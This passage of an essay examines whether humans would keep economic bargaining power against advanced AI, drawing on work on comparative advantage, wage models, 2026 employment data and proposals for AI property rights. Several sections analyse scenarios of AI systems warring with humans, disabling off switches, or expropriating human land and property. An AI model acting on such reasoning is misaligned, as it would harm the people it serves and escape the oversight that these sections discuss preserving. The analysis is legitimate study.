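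Because war destroys resources, people have some protection even if they have nothing to sell. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. But a peaceful division can still be very bad for the weaker side. If the AI side had a 95% chance of winning the same war, it could expect 76% from fighting, and humans could expect 4%. Both would still prefer a peaceful division that gave humans between 4% and 24%. If the AI side was certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, humans would have no leverage to demand a share.

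A peaceful division also has to last. Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that shifts in power make a credible bargain difficult, since both sides can expect its terms to change. Humans who expected a worse offer every year might decide to fight while they still had a chance. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly finds that, in its model, no stable peace exists once an AI system gains at least as much from confrontation as from peace, because humans foresee the attack and strike first.

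Trade itself could bring on such a shift if an AI system used its earnings to buy more computing power until it no longer had anything to fear from humans. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this risk. They suggest banning AI systems from buying weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight, with heavy penalties for those that break the rules. They also suggest ways to ensure that AI systems would still lose a lot by attacking. An off switch would help even if it worked only some of the time. So would a system that crippled the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems attacked, since they need those chips far more than people do.

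Measures of this kind raise C or destroy part of S, and they work even if human labour is worthless. But people would have to keep control of the switch, and their opponents would have strong reasons to disable it. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* doubts that humans could enforce any equilibrium once AI surpassed them. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful, partly because AI systems would want a legal order to protect them from each other. That could raise R, but only if robbing humans made AI systems worry that their own property could be taken too.

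### Weak traders in precolonial Africa

People who could neither fight nor leave have sometimes managed to trade with people strong enough to rob them. In *Trading with Bandits*, Leeson (2007) used the reports of about 20 European travellers to study villages in the interior of west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, brought cloth, alcohol, tobacco and guns from the coast and wanted ivory, beeswax and rubber. The caravans controlled the supply of guns and were often stronger than the villages they visited. Unlike Montesquieu's merchants, who could send their money abroad, these villagers could not easily move. A boycott was useless because a caravan could come back and take what they refused to sell.

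Most earlier economic models of violent theft assumed that both sides could invest in force, as Leeson notes. One example is Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney's 1994 model of relations between Native Americans and white settlers. In Leeson's model, the villagers can't invest in force, but they can decide how much to produce. If they build up a surplus for trade, the caravan does best by plundering it. If they produce barely enough to live on, the loot isn't worth the journey. So the villagers produce very little and the caravan stays at home. The result is neglect, which leaves both sides poorer than trade would.

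Credit let the villagers avoid this problem. The caravan handed over its goods in advance, and the villagers drank the alcohol and smoked the tobacco before anyone could take them back. They left the rubber in the forest until they had to pay, and sometimes took years to settle a debt. The caravan could not steal rubber that nobody had gathered, but it could collect the rubber later if it left the villagers alive and free to work. The villagers therefore kept S low in the inequality without giving up g.

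The villagers also had a reason to pay, since a cheated caravan could take whatever they did have. One trader seized ten men and ten goats from a chief who had defaulted. But a caravan that was owed rubber had a reason to keep other caravans away from its debtors. Leeson writes that debt turned the villagers from "targets of violence to productive assets".

The method worked badly when caravans came for slaves, because a village couldn't leave people ungathered as it could goods in the forest. Livestock was also hard to hide. Villages with this kind of wealth still attracted impatient caravans, and many such villages demanded tribute before they would trade. Leeson interprets the tribute as a risk premium that made patient caravans pay for the damage violent ones did. A village could charge a patient caravan up to the difference between what the caravan would gain from trade and from plunder.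 Villages often asked for things they could use up at once, such as an ox to slaughter, so that the payment didn't become new loot.

Leeson's best evidence is the timing of credit. It rarely appears in the records from the first half of the century, when slaves were the main export, but is common in the second half, after Portugal had banned the slave trade from Angola and caravans had turned to ivory, wax and rubber. This fits his explanation, but the change in goods could also explain it. Gathering rubber or hunting elephants takes months, and people often want payment in advance for long jobs even when nobody is threatening them. The German traveller Paul Pogge reported that people would be little inclined to gather their country's products without an advance, which could be true even in a safe place. So the records show that the weak often traded with the strong on credit, but not how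 much plunder the credit prevented.

### Could people hold little and deal on credit?

The villagers were weak, but the caravans wanted the goods they could gather. If AI-run firms wanted nothing that people could make, the firms would have no reason to lend to them. People could still borrow against their property, but the lender could seize it instead of waiting to be repaid. They could also borrow against an income from the state, and their creditors would then want the state to keep paying it. If taxes on the same firms paid for that income, though, the firms would be funding their own repayment.

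People could still copy the other half of the villagers' strategy and own little that was worth taking. With C at 5 and no fear among onlookers, trade survives if S is at most 15 when g is 1, or at most 5 when g is 0. But much of what people need to live, including farmland, fresh water and sunlight on fields, is hard to hide or make worthless to others, so they would be more like the villages with cattle. Digital wealth is easier to protect, because its owner can lock it with a secret key. But a robber could torture the owner to get the key, as King John got his ten thousand marks by pulling a man's teeth.

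People could also set up their property so that it works only with their cooperation. A factory that stops when its owner withdraws a password is worth less to a thief, provided the thief can't rebuild the controls. This would work best against a thief who was strong but not very skilled, and a firm run by advanced AI would probably be very skilled.

Tribute has a closer modern equivalent. Governments could tax firms that want to trade and use the money to compensate people whom others have robbed. Competition among firms would help governments set a good price. Where many caravans came, villagers could bargain hard, and one traveller complained that people who already had plenty of cloth asked more than he could afford. But the tax could never exceed what a firm gained by trading instead of taking. In the first numerical example, trade is worth 100 and seizure 60, so the tax could be at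 most 40. When g falls to 1 and C to 5, seizure is worth more than trade, and a firm would pay no tax to trade.

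## Whether AI-run firms would still want human workers and customers

How far the gains from trade would fall depends on what people could still sell to AI-run firms and on whether those firms would lose much without them as customers. Some economists think people could keep their jobs even if AI systems became better than people at every job. They rely on comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries trade. The principle is sound, but it guarantees less than people often assume.

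### What comparative advantage guarantees

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than someone else would have to give up. Suppose an AI system can cook 20 meals an hour and a person can cook 2. The AI system can also design engines, which the person can't do. Every hour the AI system spends cooking is an hour it can't spend designing engines, whereas the person gives up no designs by cooking. So she has a comparative advantage in meals, even though the AI system cooks ten times as fast.

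What she can earn depends on the value of AI time. If a firm can get AI time for $0.10 an hour, an AI meal costs half a cent, and nobody will pay her more than one cent for an hour's cooking. If AI time is scarce and would bring in $1,000 an hour designing engines, each AI meal costs $50 in lost design work, and a firm would gain by paying her anything up to $100 an hour. In general:

highest hourly wage = (person's output per hour ÷ AI's output per hour) × value of an hour of AI time

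At either price, she has a comparative advantage in cooking and a firm could gain by hiring her. The principle guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that she could live on what she earned. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that it also doesn't establish how many jobs there would be or who would get most of the gains.

One cent an hour is far below subsistence at today's prices, but AI would also make things cheaper. At half a cent a meal, an hour's pay would buy two meals, which is what she could have cooked for herself in an hour. But half a cent covers only the cooking. Producing the ingredients takes land, water and energy, and she also needs somewhere to live. If AI-run firms bid up the price of land, a cent won't buy her a meal. The dispute about wages is therefore largely about resources that AI systems need and can't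 easily make more of.

A worker can also earn a good wage without having much bargaining power. If the firm pays her the full $100, it saves nothing by employing her instead of the AI system, so it loses nothing if she quits. If it pays her $60, it would lose $40 an hour if she quit. Workers today have extra leverage because finding and training a replacement takes time, but a firm that can start another copy of an AI system in seconds avoids that delay.

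### Noah Smith on scarce computing power

The best-known case for lasting jobs is economics writer Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion post that he republished with clarifications in 2026. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. But he argues that AI needs computing power, or compute, which will always be limited. People can work without it, so employing them frees compute for other uses.

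In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. If the AI system works as an engineer and the human as a doctor, they produce $2,200. If the AI system sees the patients, society gets $1,000 plus the value of whatever the human does instead. So the human keeps the job, even though the AI system is five times as productive at it.

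The usual reply is that compute will become extremely cheap. Noah Smith answers that abundant AI would make society richer, and a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI. The value of AI time in its best use would therefore keep rising, he argues, and firms would leave the less valuable jobs to people. He suggests that if average income reached $10 million a year, rich people wouldn't think twice about paying $2,000 to see a doctor.

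But the wage ceiling also depends on how much AI time a job takes. If the AI cook improves from 20 meals an hour to 200, the ceiling falls from $100 to $10, even though AI time is still worth $1,000 an hour. According to *Economic impact of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, AI work that cost $1,000 would cost less than ten cents within four years. Costs may not fall as fast for jobs as for tests, and the trend may slow. But these costs already include what firms pay for scarce compute, so scarcity hasn't kept the price of this kind of work up.

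The most capable AI is still scarce, however. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using frontier models. Since agents can work day and night, they could work about as many hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time workers. More than three billion people work today. But the same chips could run billions of agents using efficient open models. For the next year or two, people probably have more protection in jobs that only the best models can do.

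Noah Smith claims only that well-paid work for nearly everyone is possible. His argument requires a constraint that limits AI but not people, such as the supply of chips. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too. If firms could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might profit by outbidding people for fuel and food. Smith thinks the rising cost of chip factories makes this less likely, and he wants laws to limit how much land and energy data centres can use. Those laws would depend on voters and governments, so even his optimistic case doesn't rely on the market alone.

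### Wages when firms can multiply AI labour

Noah Smith expects the value of AI time to rise without limit. In the basic model of *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, the value of a unit of compute instead settles at a fixed level, and wages settle with it. Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing.

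The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include crafts or hospitality. Restrepo shows that AI eventually enters all bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would limit the growth of the whole economy.

Ricardo's example can mislead when one trading partner is vastly larger than the other. The larger partner has to make both goods itself, because the smaller one can't supply enough, and the larger partner's costs then set the price. In the example, the AI economy cooks most of the meals rather than specialising in engines and leaving the cooking to people, and the human cook is paid for each meal what it costs the AI economy to make one.

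People in bottleneck work earn the value of the compute they save, which is the wage ceiling in the formula. Supplementary work that firms leave to people pays less than this ceiling, since firms would otherwise automate it. Total wages therefore stop growing while output keeps growing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains therefore have at least 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. If AGI arrived with no more computers than this, people would still supply nearly all of the economy's brainpower, and computing capacity would have to double at least 16 times to match theirs. He cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make human work a negligible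 share of the total.

Restrepo argues that if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Otherwise they could set up an enclave without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. Some occupations could still lose heavily. Workers do better in a version of the model where AI also does science, because its equations imply that wages rise with technology even as labour's share of income shrinks.

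The enclave would have to compete with AI-run firms for farmland and energy, though. Restrepo answers that total income from wages and land would still rise. Families that own land would benefit, but those that rent their homes could see their wages fall and their rent go up.

In the model, workers have almost no collective leverage even where wages hold up. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." A general strike would reduce AI-run firms' output only slightly, while the strikers would lose all their earnings.

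Restrepo assumes that machines can eventually do physical work too. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions this. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, can be very hard for machines. The paper extends Restrepo's model and finds that if some essential physical tasks still need people, labour can keep a positive share of income however much compute there is. In that case, a strike by those workers would still disrupt production.

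### A rise before the fall

Wage trends before full automation also matter, because people may judge their prospects by them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which production requires every task and machines take over tasks in order of how much computing they need, starting with the least. Automation therefore pushes pay up by raising output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but also pushes it down by crowding workers into fewer tasks.

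At first the gain in output is larger, so wages rise. In one example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and the tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level by the time machines can do about 83% of tasks. They then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%, which leaves workers where they would have been without automation.

Building more machines can postpone the fall in wages, because plentiful capital makes human labour scarce again. If enough tasks are always too hard for machines, wages can rise forever. But if machines become able to do every task, Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest. The collapse can begin well before full automation. In a fast scenario described in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's summary of the scenarios, full automation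 takes five years and wages begin to collapse in the third.

In this model, wages rise fastest shortly before they collapse, so rising wages are poor evidence that people will keep their bargaining power. Workers might see no reason to demand other protections until they had lost the power to get them.

### Barnett on wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, takes up the problem of scarce land. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard equation for output:

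output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

L is labour, K is capital such as factories, W is land and A is the level of technology. An AI system that can do any job counts as extra labour. Suppose c is 0.2 and firms multiply both labour and capital by 1,000 while land stays fixed. The wage is then multiplied by 1,000 to the power of −0.2, a fall of about 75%. Technology would have to become four times as productive to bring wages back to their original level.

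Barnett thinks technology may well improve that fast for many years, since AI systems would do research too, but he doesn't think it can forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AI workers competing for the same land and energy would push wages down. Wages could also crash much sooner if firms added AI workers faster than they could build factories and railways for them to use.

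For most of history, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long. People starved or had fewer children until labour became scarce enough for the survivors to earn a living again. AI workers need only electricity and hardware, so if one costs less to run than a person costs to feed, wages can stay below the cost of food no matter how many people die.

Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. He doesn't derive these odds from the equation, so they are best read as one informed person's opinion. He agrees that comparative advantage would still let people find work, but doubts this would reassure anyone if the wage were too low to buy food.

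Barnett and Noah Smith disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think people would be in danger if AI competed with them for land and energy. Noah Smith expects the difficulty of making chips to limit that competition, or governments to limit it if necessary. Barnett expects AI workers to multiply until something scarcer than chips limits their number.

### Yudkowsky on sunlight

The argument so far assumes that firms pay for what they use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, asks what superintelligent systems would do if they could simply take it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he disputes the claim that such systems would leave us alone because the solar system is so big. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, the same fraction as $77 of the $170 billion he says the businessman Bernard Arnault has. Arnault could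 easily spare $77, but he won't send it to a stranger just because he is rich.

People might hope to trade their work for the sunlight. Yudkowsky imagines two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that make hotdogs and buns. Freedonia is better at making both, and each country wants 30 of each. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. With trade, Freedonia needs 25 and Sylvania needs 45, so both gain, as Ricardo said.

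Freedonia gains only one hour from the trade. If it could save two hours by using Sylvania's land itself, it would do better to take the land, as long as doing so took little enough effort. In the trade-or-take inequality, comparative advantage shows that g is above zero but not that it is larger than what there is to steal. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could turn $77 of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could make with the same sunlight. He adds that Europeans didn't always find it more profitable to trade with Native Americans than to take their land.

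This argument is about expropriation, and it assumes that no court or rival can stop the AI systems. If the systems had to buy the sunlight, people could refuse to sell or name a price. If the systems care about people at all, it also helps that keeping everyone's body running takes only about 800 billion watts, or 100 watts each. Yudkowsky accepts this, but says that the systems' caring would then have saved people, and that the size of the solar system would have had very little to do with it.

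### What happened to the horses

Both sides use horses as a warning. After cars and lorries arrived, horses could still pull carts, and that was still their comparative advantage, but it didn't save them. Noah Smith explains that their food became cheaper, but stables took up valuable city land and looking after horses took people's time. Owners found better uses for both and sent their horses to slaughter.

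The comparison between horses and human workers is right about wages, since the work of either can be worth something but less than their upkeep. But horses were more like slaves than workers, because they owned nothing and their owners collected the earnings, decided how many to breed and chose when to slaughter them. A horse whose work no longer covered the cost of its feed couldn't live on rent from land, trade with other horses or vote to tax the machines that replaced it.

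People can do all of these things as long as their property and votes still count. Unlike the horses that cars replaced, workers replaced by AI may have relatives who own the AI companies.

People have sometimes lost what they needed to higher bidders, even when they had legal rights. Noah Smith mentions that farming businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. He also cites the view that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. Buyers far away could pay more, so people could go without even if nobody disliked them.

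### Whether firms need people's custom

Even if widespread poverty would leave firms without customers, a single firm has little reason to raise wages to prevent it. Its workers would spend most of the extra money elsewhere, so the firm would pay the whole cost and get only a small part of the benefit.

Firms as a group don't need the public as customers either, as long as someone else buys what they make. A mine could sell metal to a chip maker, which sells chips to a robot maker, which sells robots to the mine. If all three are expanding, each can sell its whole output to the next. If such an economy produces goods worth 100, spends 90 on new machines and power stations, and sends 10 to its owners, it has no unsold goods, even though it pays no wages and has no ordinary customers. *The economics of transformative AI*, a talk by Korinek, says the economy can run "of the machines, by the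 machines, and for the machines".

A human owner would presumably want something from the production, such as houses, medicine or fame. Nobody knows what AI systems acting for themselves would want. They might keep building machines for a purpose of their own that doesn't involve selling to humans.

People could still have money after their wages fell. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, three founders of a company that aims to automate work, argue in *Life after work* (2025) that full automation would probably make most people vastly better off. They expect wages to collapse, but people would also have investment income, and goods would be better and cheaper. How many people would benefit depends on who owns the investments. Korinek and Suh's model can't settle this, because it has a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. A fall in wages can't ruin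 that household as it could a real one that owns nothing.

People who spend dividends or benefits would have some leverage over the firms that sell to them, but perhaps not much, because a firm gains only the profit on each sale. Suppose the government taxes a firm $1 to support people who then spend that dollar on the firm's goods, which cost 80 cents to make. The firm gets its dollar back but has given up the goods, so it would be 80 cents better off with neither the tax nor the sale. A firm that sells only to other firms would get nothing back for its tax.

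Grocers, landlords and other firms with many human customers would want these benefits to continue if they paid no tax towards them. These firms could be useful political allies while they made up a large part of the economy. If machines bought a growing share of what firms produced, these allies would have less influence, even if people's spending never fell.

### Work that people want from a person

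Some customers may want to deal with a human however good the machines are. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, describes the "relational sector" as one thing that might stay scarce. It consists of services in which customers pay partly for the human relationship. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society might choose to reserve for people. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything.

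Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is as strong as people think. He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly, never gets tired and is as good as the best human therapists combined. He asks whether you would still insist on a human, or keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. If enough compute can make up for the lack of a human, the wage ceiling applies to these jobs too.

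His reply works better for some services than for others. A patient mostly wants to get well, so a better doctor can replace a kinder one. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, but someone watching a tournament between people wants to see a person win, which more compute can't provide.

How much people could earn by selling human services depends on who has money to spend. If a million rich owners each spent $10 million a year on these services, the $10 trillion total would come to $2,500 a year for each of four billion workers. Most people would get less, because the owners would probably prefer the most talented performers and the most charming companions. AI systems acting for themselves might not want human company at all.

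People without rich customers could still work for each other. A cook and a hairdresser who have nothing to offer an AI-run firm can swap dinners for haircuts, if they have a kitchen and ingredients. That might give them a decent life, but it wouldn't give them leverage over the firms.

### Human leverage in late 2026

Employers still depend on people. In most rich countries, workers receive more than half of all income, whereas in Restrepo's model their share eventually falls to near zero. Labour's share changes with profits, rents and the business cycle, so small changes in it would be weak evidence of AI's effects. Studies of hiring give earlier evidence of those effects.

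*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed American study and uses payroll records covering millions of workers. It reports that AI has not caused visible job losses across the whole economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less exposed group.

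Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay has changed much less than employment. Employment has fallen most where young workers rely on knowledge they could get from textbooks. Experienced workers whose skills come from practice have done better, and in some jobs employers have taken on more of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before many people used generative AI. It is also larger in their sample than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already called the AI explanation flawed when the study's headline figure was 16%.

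The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily isn't clearly different from that at other firms.

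The Bank of Canada also finds that unemployed people have had more trouble finding jobs highly exposed to AI, but workers in those jobs have not lost or left them much more often than other workers. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. A later Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, which suggests something besides AI is hurting young people.

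If AI is part of the cause, people who haven't been hired yet are losing leverage first. An experienced employee can still threaten to leave, because her employer would lose what she knows. A graduate whom nobody hires has no work to withhold. The firm loses nothing today by not hiring her, though it may later run short of experienced staff.

Most firms are also far from being run by AI. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. A firm that uses AI to draft letters or answer customers is still run by people and still depends on them.

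### The economists' letter and the pace of change

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence open letter about AI and the economy. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that the organiser was Stanford's digital economy lab, which also produced the American payroll study. The signatories warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They mention large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity.

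The signatories want leaders to build institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans". This would help preserve bargaining power as well as pay, because losing a worker hurts an employer more if that worker makes the machines more productive. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed, added that societies should choose democratically rather than just let market forces play out. The letter shows that many leading economists take the danger seriously, but it includes no estimate of how likely it is.

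In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the timing of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change, rather than on AI's abilities. The French survey supports this argument, as firms now have less trouble adopting AI than getting lasting improvements from it.

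If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that organisations will change slowly, people may keep their jobs and leverage for years after AI could replace them. That would give them time to secure other protections while employers and governments still needed their work. But the argument is mainly about pace, and it doesn't show that wages would hold up once organisations had changed. Some institutions could also keep human workers much longer than others. A hospital legally required to employ human doctors will keep them however cheap the alternative becomes, as long as voters can defend the law, while a software company with no such requirement may keep its programmers only until a rival with no programmers starts to undercut it.

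## Whether property law would protect human owners who produce nothing

People with no work to sell could still live on income from their property, as long as nobody took it. In the trade-or-take inequality, g would be zero, and their safety would depend largely on R, what a robber loses when onlookers start to fear for their own property. If AI systems also owned property, they would be among the onlookers, and they might protect human owners to keep their own property safe, even if no human had anything useful to offer.

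### Retiring among robots

The idea that property law could protect humans who produce nothing goes back at least to the economist Robin Hanson. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares choosing what sort of future robots we want to choosing a country to live in. He was responding to his students, most of whom wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Someone who had to emigrate, he replies, would look for a place where she could prosper and where the law kept theft and violence in check. She wouldn't look for a nation of sickly people, or study how the locals answered surveys about their values. Once robots far surpass us, Hanson thinks, we will be like people choosing a country to retire in. We will have few skills to offer, so we will mostly need our hosts to respect our savings.

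Property law's protection of human owners depends on robots using "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. A foreign pensioner's savings are fairly safe when the locals rely on the same banks and courts. If robots had a separate law for their own dealings, they could abolish the law they share with humans without losing anything.

The researcher Katja Grace doubted Hanson at first, then worked out why he might be right. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, she describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Two things can hold that group together even if its members aren't kind. First, anyone who tries to organise a majority against the law risks punishment each time they approach a new recruit. Second, if the majority does loot a minority, its members are left in a smaller group that has learned how to loot minorities,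 so many of them could be looted next.

Grace admitted that the evidence is hard to interpret. Nobody conspires to rob the left-handed, but either law or kindness could explain that. Criminals and hated minorities are a better test because kindness is less likely to protect them. She thought that even they usually did better than they would without law, but she hadn't looked into it extensively.

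She also thinks shared values could be worth far more than trade. In *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, she compares trading with the world economy to having that whole economy devoted to pleasing you. Hanson argues in *Chalmers Reply #2* that law is more achievable, because enforcing contracts between generations would be far easier than proving that every future AI system will keep benign values.

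### Assadi's argument from obsolescence

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, turns this into a detailed argument. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded to automate work. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems with lasting goals get the right to earn wages and own property, and they build up savings.
2. Human work eventually loses its value, but people still own land, shares and other assets.
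3. If AI systems robbed these people, they would show that the strong may rob owners who no longer produce anything.
4. AI keeps improving, so each system can expect newer ones to make it obsolete. It will then be an unproductive owner too.
5. Each system therefore has a reason to defend human property, even when stealing it would be easy.

An AI system that expected its own property to be safe could still be worse off if someone else's were seized, because owners who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, which leaves less for everyone else to buy.

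Salib and Goldstein also want AI systems to be able to own property and make contracts, but their proposal protects people only while AI systems want to buy something from them, a condition Assadi's argument doesn't rely on.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because seizing everything Alaskans own would destroy trust in property and wreck the economy.

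However, other Americans would gain only about $3,000 each from taking Alaskans' property, much less than a typical household would be putting at risk. In the February 2026 podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan adds that Alaskans would put up some fight and that other Americans can easily imagine themselves in the same position. Assadi calls the example a hypothetical and doesn't offer it as evidence.

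Assadi's historical evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised Soviet Russia's industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and suppressed private trade between 1918 and 1921. Lenin reportedly predicted that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within six months. According to the figures Assadi gives Filan, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their population. Within a few years, Lenin gave up on abolishing property.

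Russia was also in a civil war, so the policy can't account for the whole collapse. In addition, the Bolsheviks took from people who produced things, and a peasant who expects soldiers to seize his grain will plant less next year. A rentier in an AI economy produces nothing, so seizing her property does no direct harm to output. It would reduce output only if productive owners concluded that they could be next.

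Taking one group's property doesn't always destroy confidence in other property rights. After the Second World War, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea made landlords give up land to their tenants at low prices, and all three economies then grew quickly. Assadi's plan would abolish a whole class of property, because firms could no longer own their AI systems. He compares this to the end of slavery, after which people went on owning everything else. If lawmakers can cancel one kind of ownership without destroying confidence in the rest, AI systems might be able to cancel human ownership and keep their own. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, a long commentary on the economics of advanced AI, expects them to do this at some point if humans aren't already losing their wealth fast enough.

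### A line between useful and useless owners

Filan raises the same worry. Property rights help an economy by encouraging production. If humans produce nothing, AI systems could rob them and still respect the property of every owner who does useful work.

Assadi replies that this line wouldn't reassure a working AI system for long. He imagines three kinds of system, A, B and C. The A systems are the weakest. They are still useful, but they can expect better ones to replace them. They would then be idle owners with savings, just like the humans, so a rule against owners who don't work would hurt them too.

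But some AI systems might never have to retire, because engineers could keep upgrading them. Assadi asks why engineers couldn't upgrade people as well. Filan thinks that would be harder, because developers can design an AI system with upgrades in mind, but nobody designed the human brain. An AI system also loses little if its successor shares its goals. For example, a system whose only goal is to make more paperclips loses nothing when a better paperclip maker takes over its savings. Assadi's argument therefore depends on new systems having different goals from old ones.

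Progress might also end one day, and the best possible system would have no successor to fear. Filan imagines such systems doing 60% of all work, weaker AI systems doing 40% and humans doing none. Assadi answers that the weaker systems might strike or demand higher wages if they saw the stronger ones rob humans. Filan points out that the stronger systems could then destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thinks the weaker systems could wreck their own data centres first. He adds that small models may always be best for simple, repetitive jobs, so the winners would have to build new small models. In this version of the argument, the weaker systems' bargaining power protects humans, but only while the strongest systems still need the weaker ones.

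An AI system also risks more by robbing humans if it already owns more. Suppose a system has savings of 100, its share of the loot would be 50, and the robbery puts everything it owns at risk. The robbery pays unless the chance of losing everything is more than one in three. If its share is only 5, a risk of about 5% is enough to deter it. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest when humans own little compared with AI systems. It is weakest at the beginning, when humans own almost everything and AI systems have few savings to lose, though people may still have useful work to offer at that stage.

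### Agreement among AI systems

Secure property is what game theorists call a focal point, an arrangement that each party keeps to because it expects the others to. AI systems could switch to a different focal point, such as a rule that only AI systems may own things. If they trusted each other completely, they could rob humans without fearing that other AI systems would rob them next.

Assadi doubts that AI systems would trust each other that much. Even perfectly rational parties may hide what they know or be unable to guarantee that they will keep their promises. Sharing their code wouldn't solve this, because nobody can reliably read a neural network's intentions from its contents. Two groups of AI systems could build a "treaty bot" together to enforce a deal, but one might secretly leave a back door in it.

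AI systems might not need to trust one another much to seize human property if there were an obvious place to stop. Grace warns that looting a minority sets a weaker precedent when a clear boundary separates it from everyone else, since no similar boundary marks out the next victim. The boundary between humans and machines is very clear. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Zvi quotes, says that expecting superintelligent systems to respect human property law is like writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

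Grace and Assadi would try to blur the boundary between humans and AI. Grace would like a vast range of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship between them, and thinks it would be terrible to put humans and robots under different laws. Assadi expects people and AI systems to form mixed coalitions. He argues that denying AI systems rights would sharpen the boundary by giving them all the same grievance, and notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

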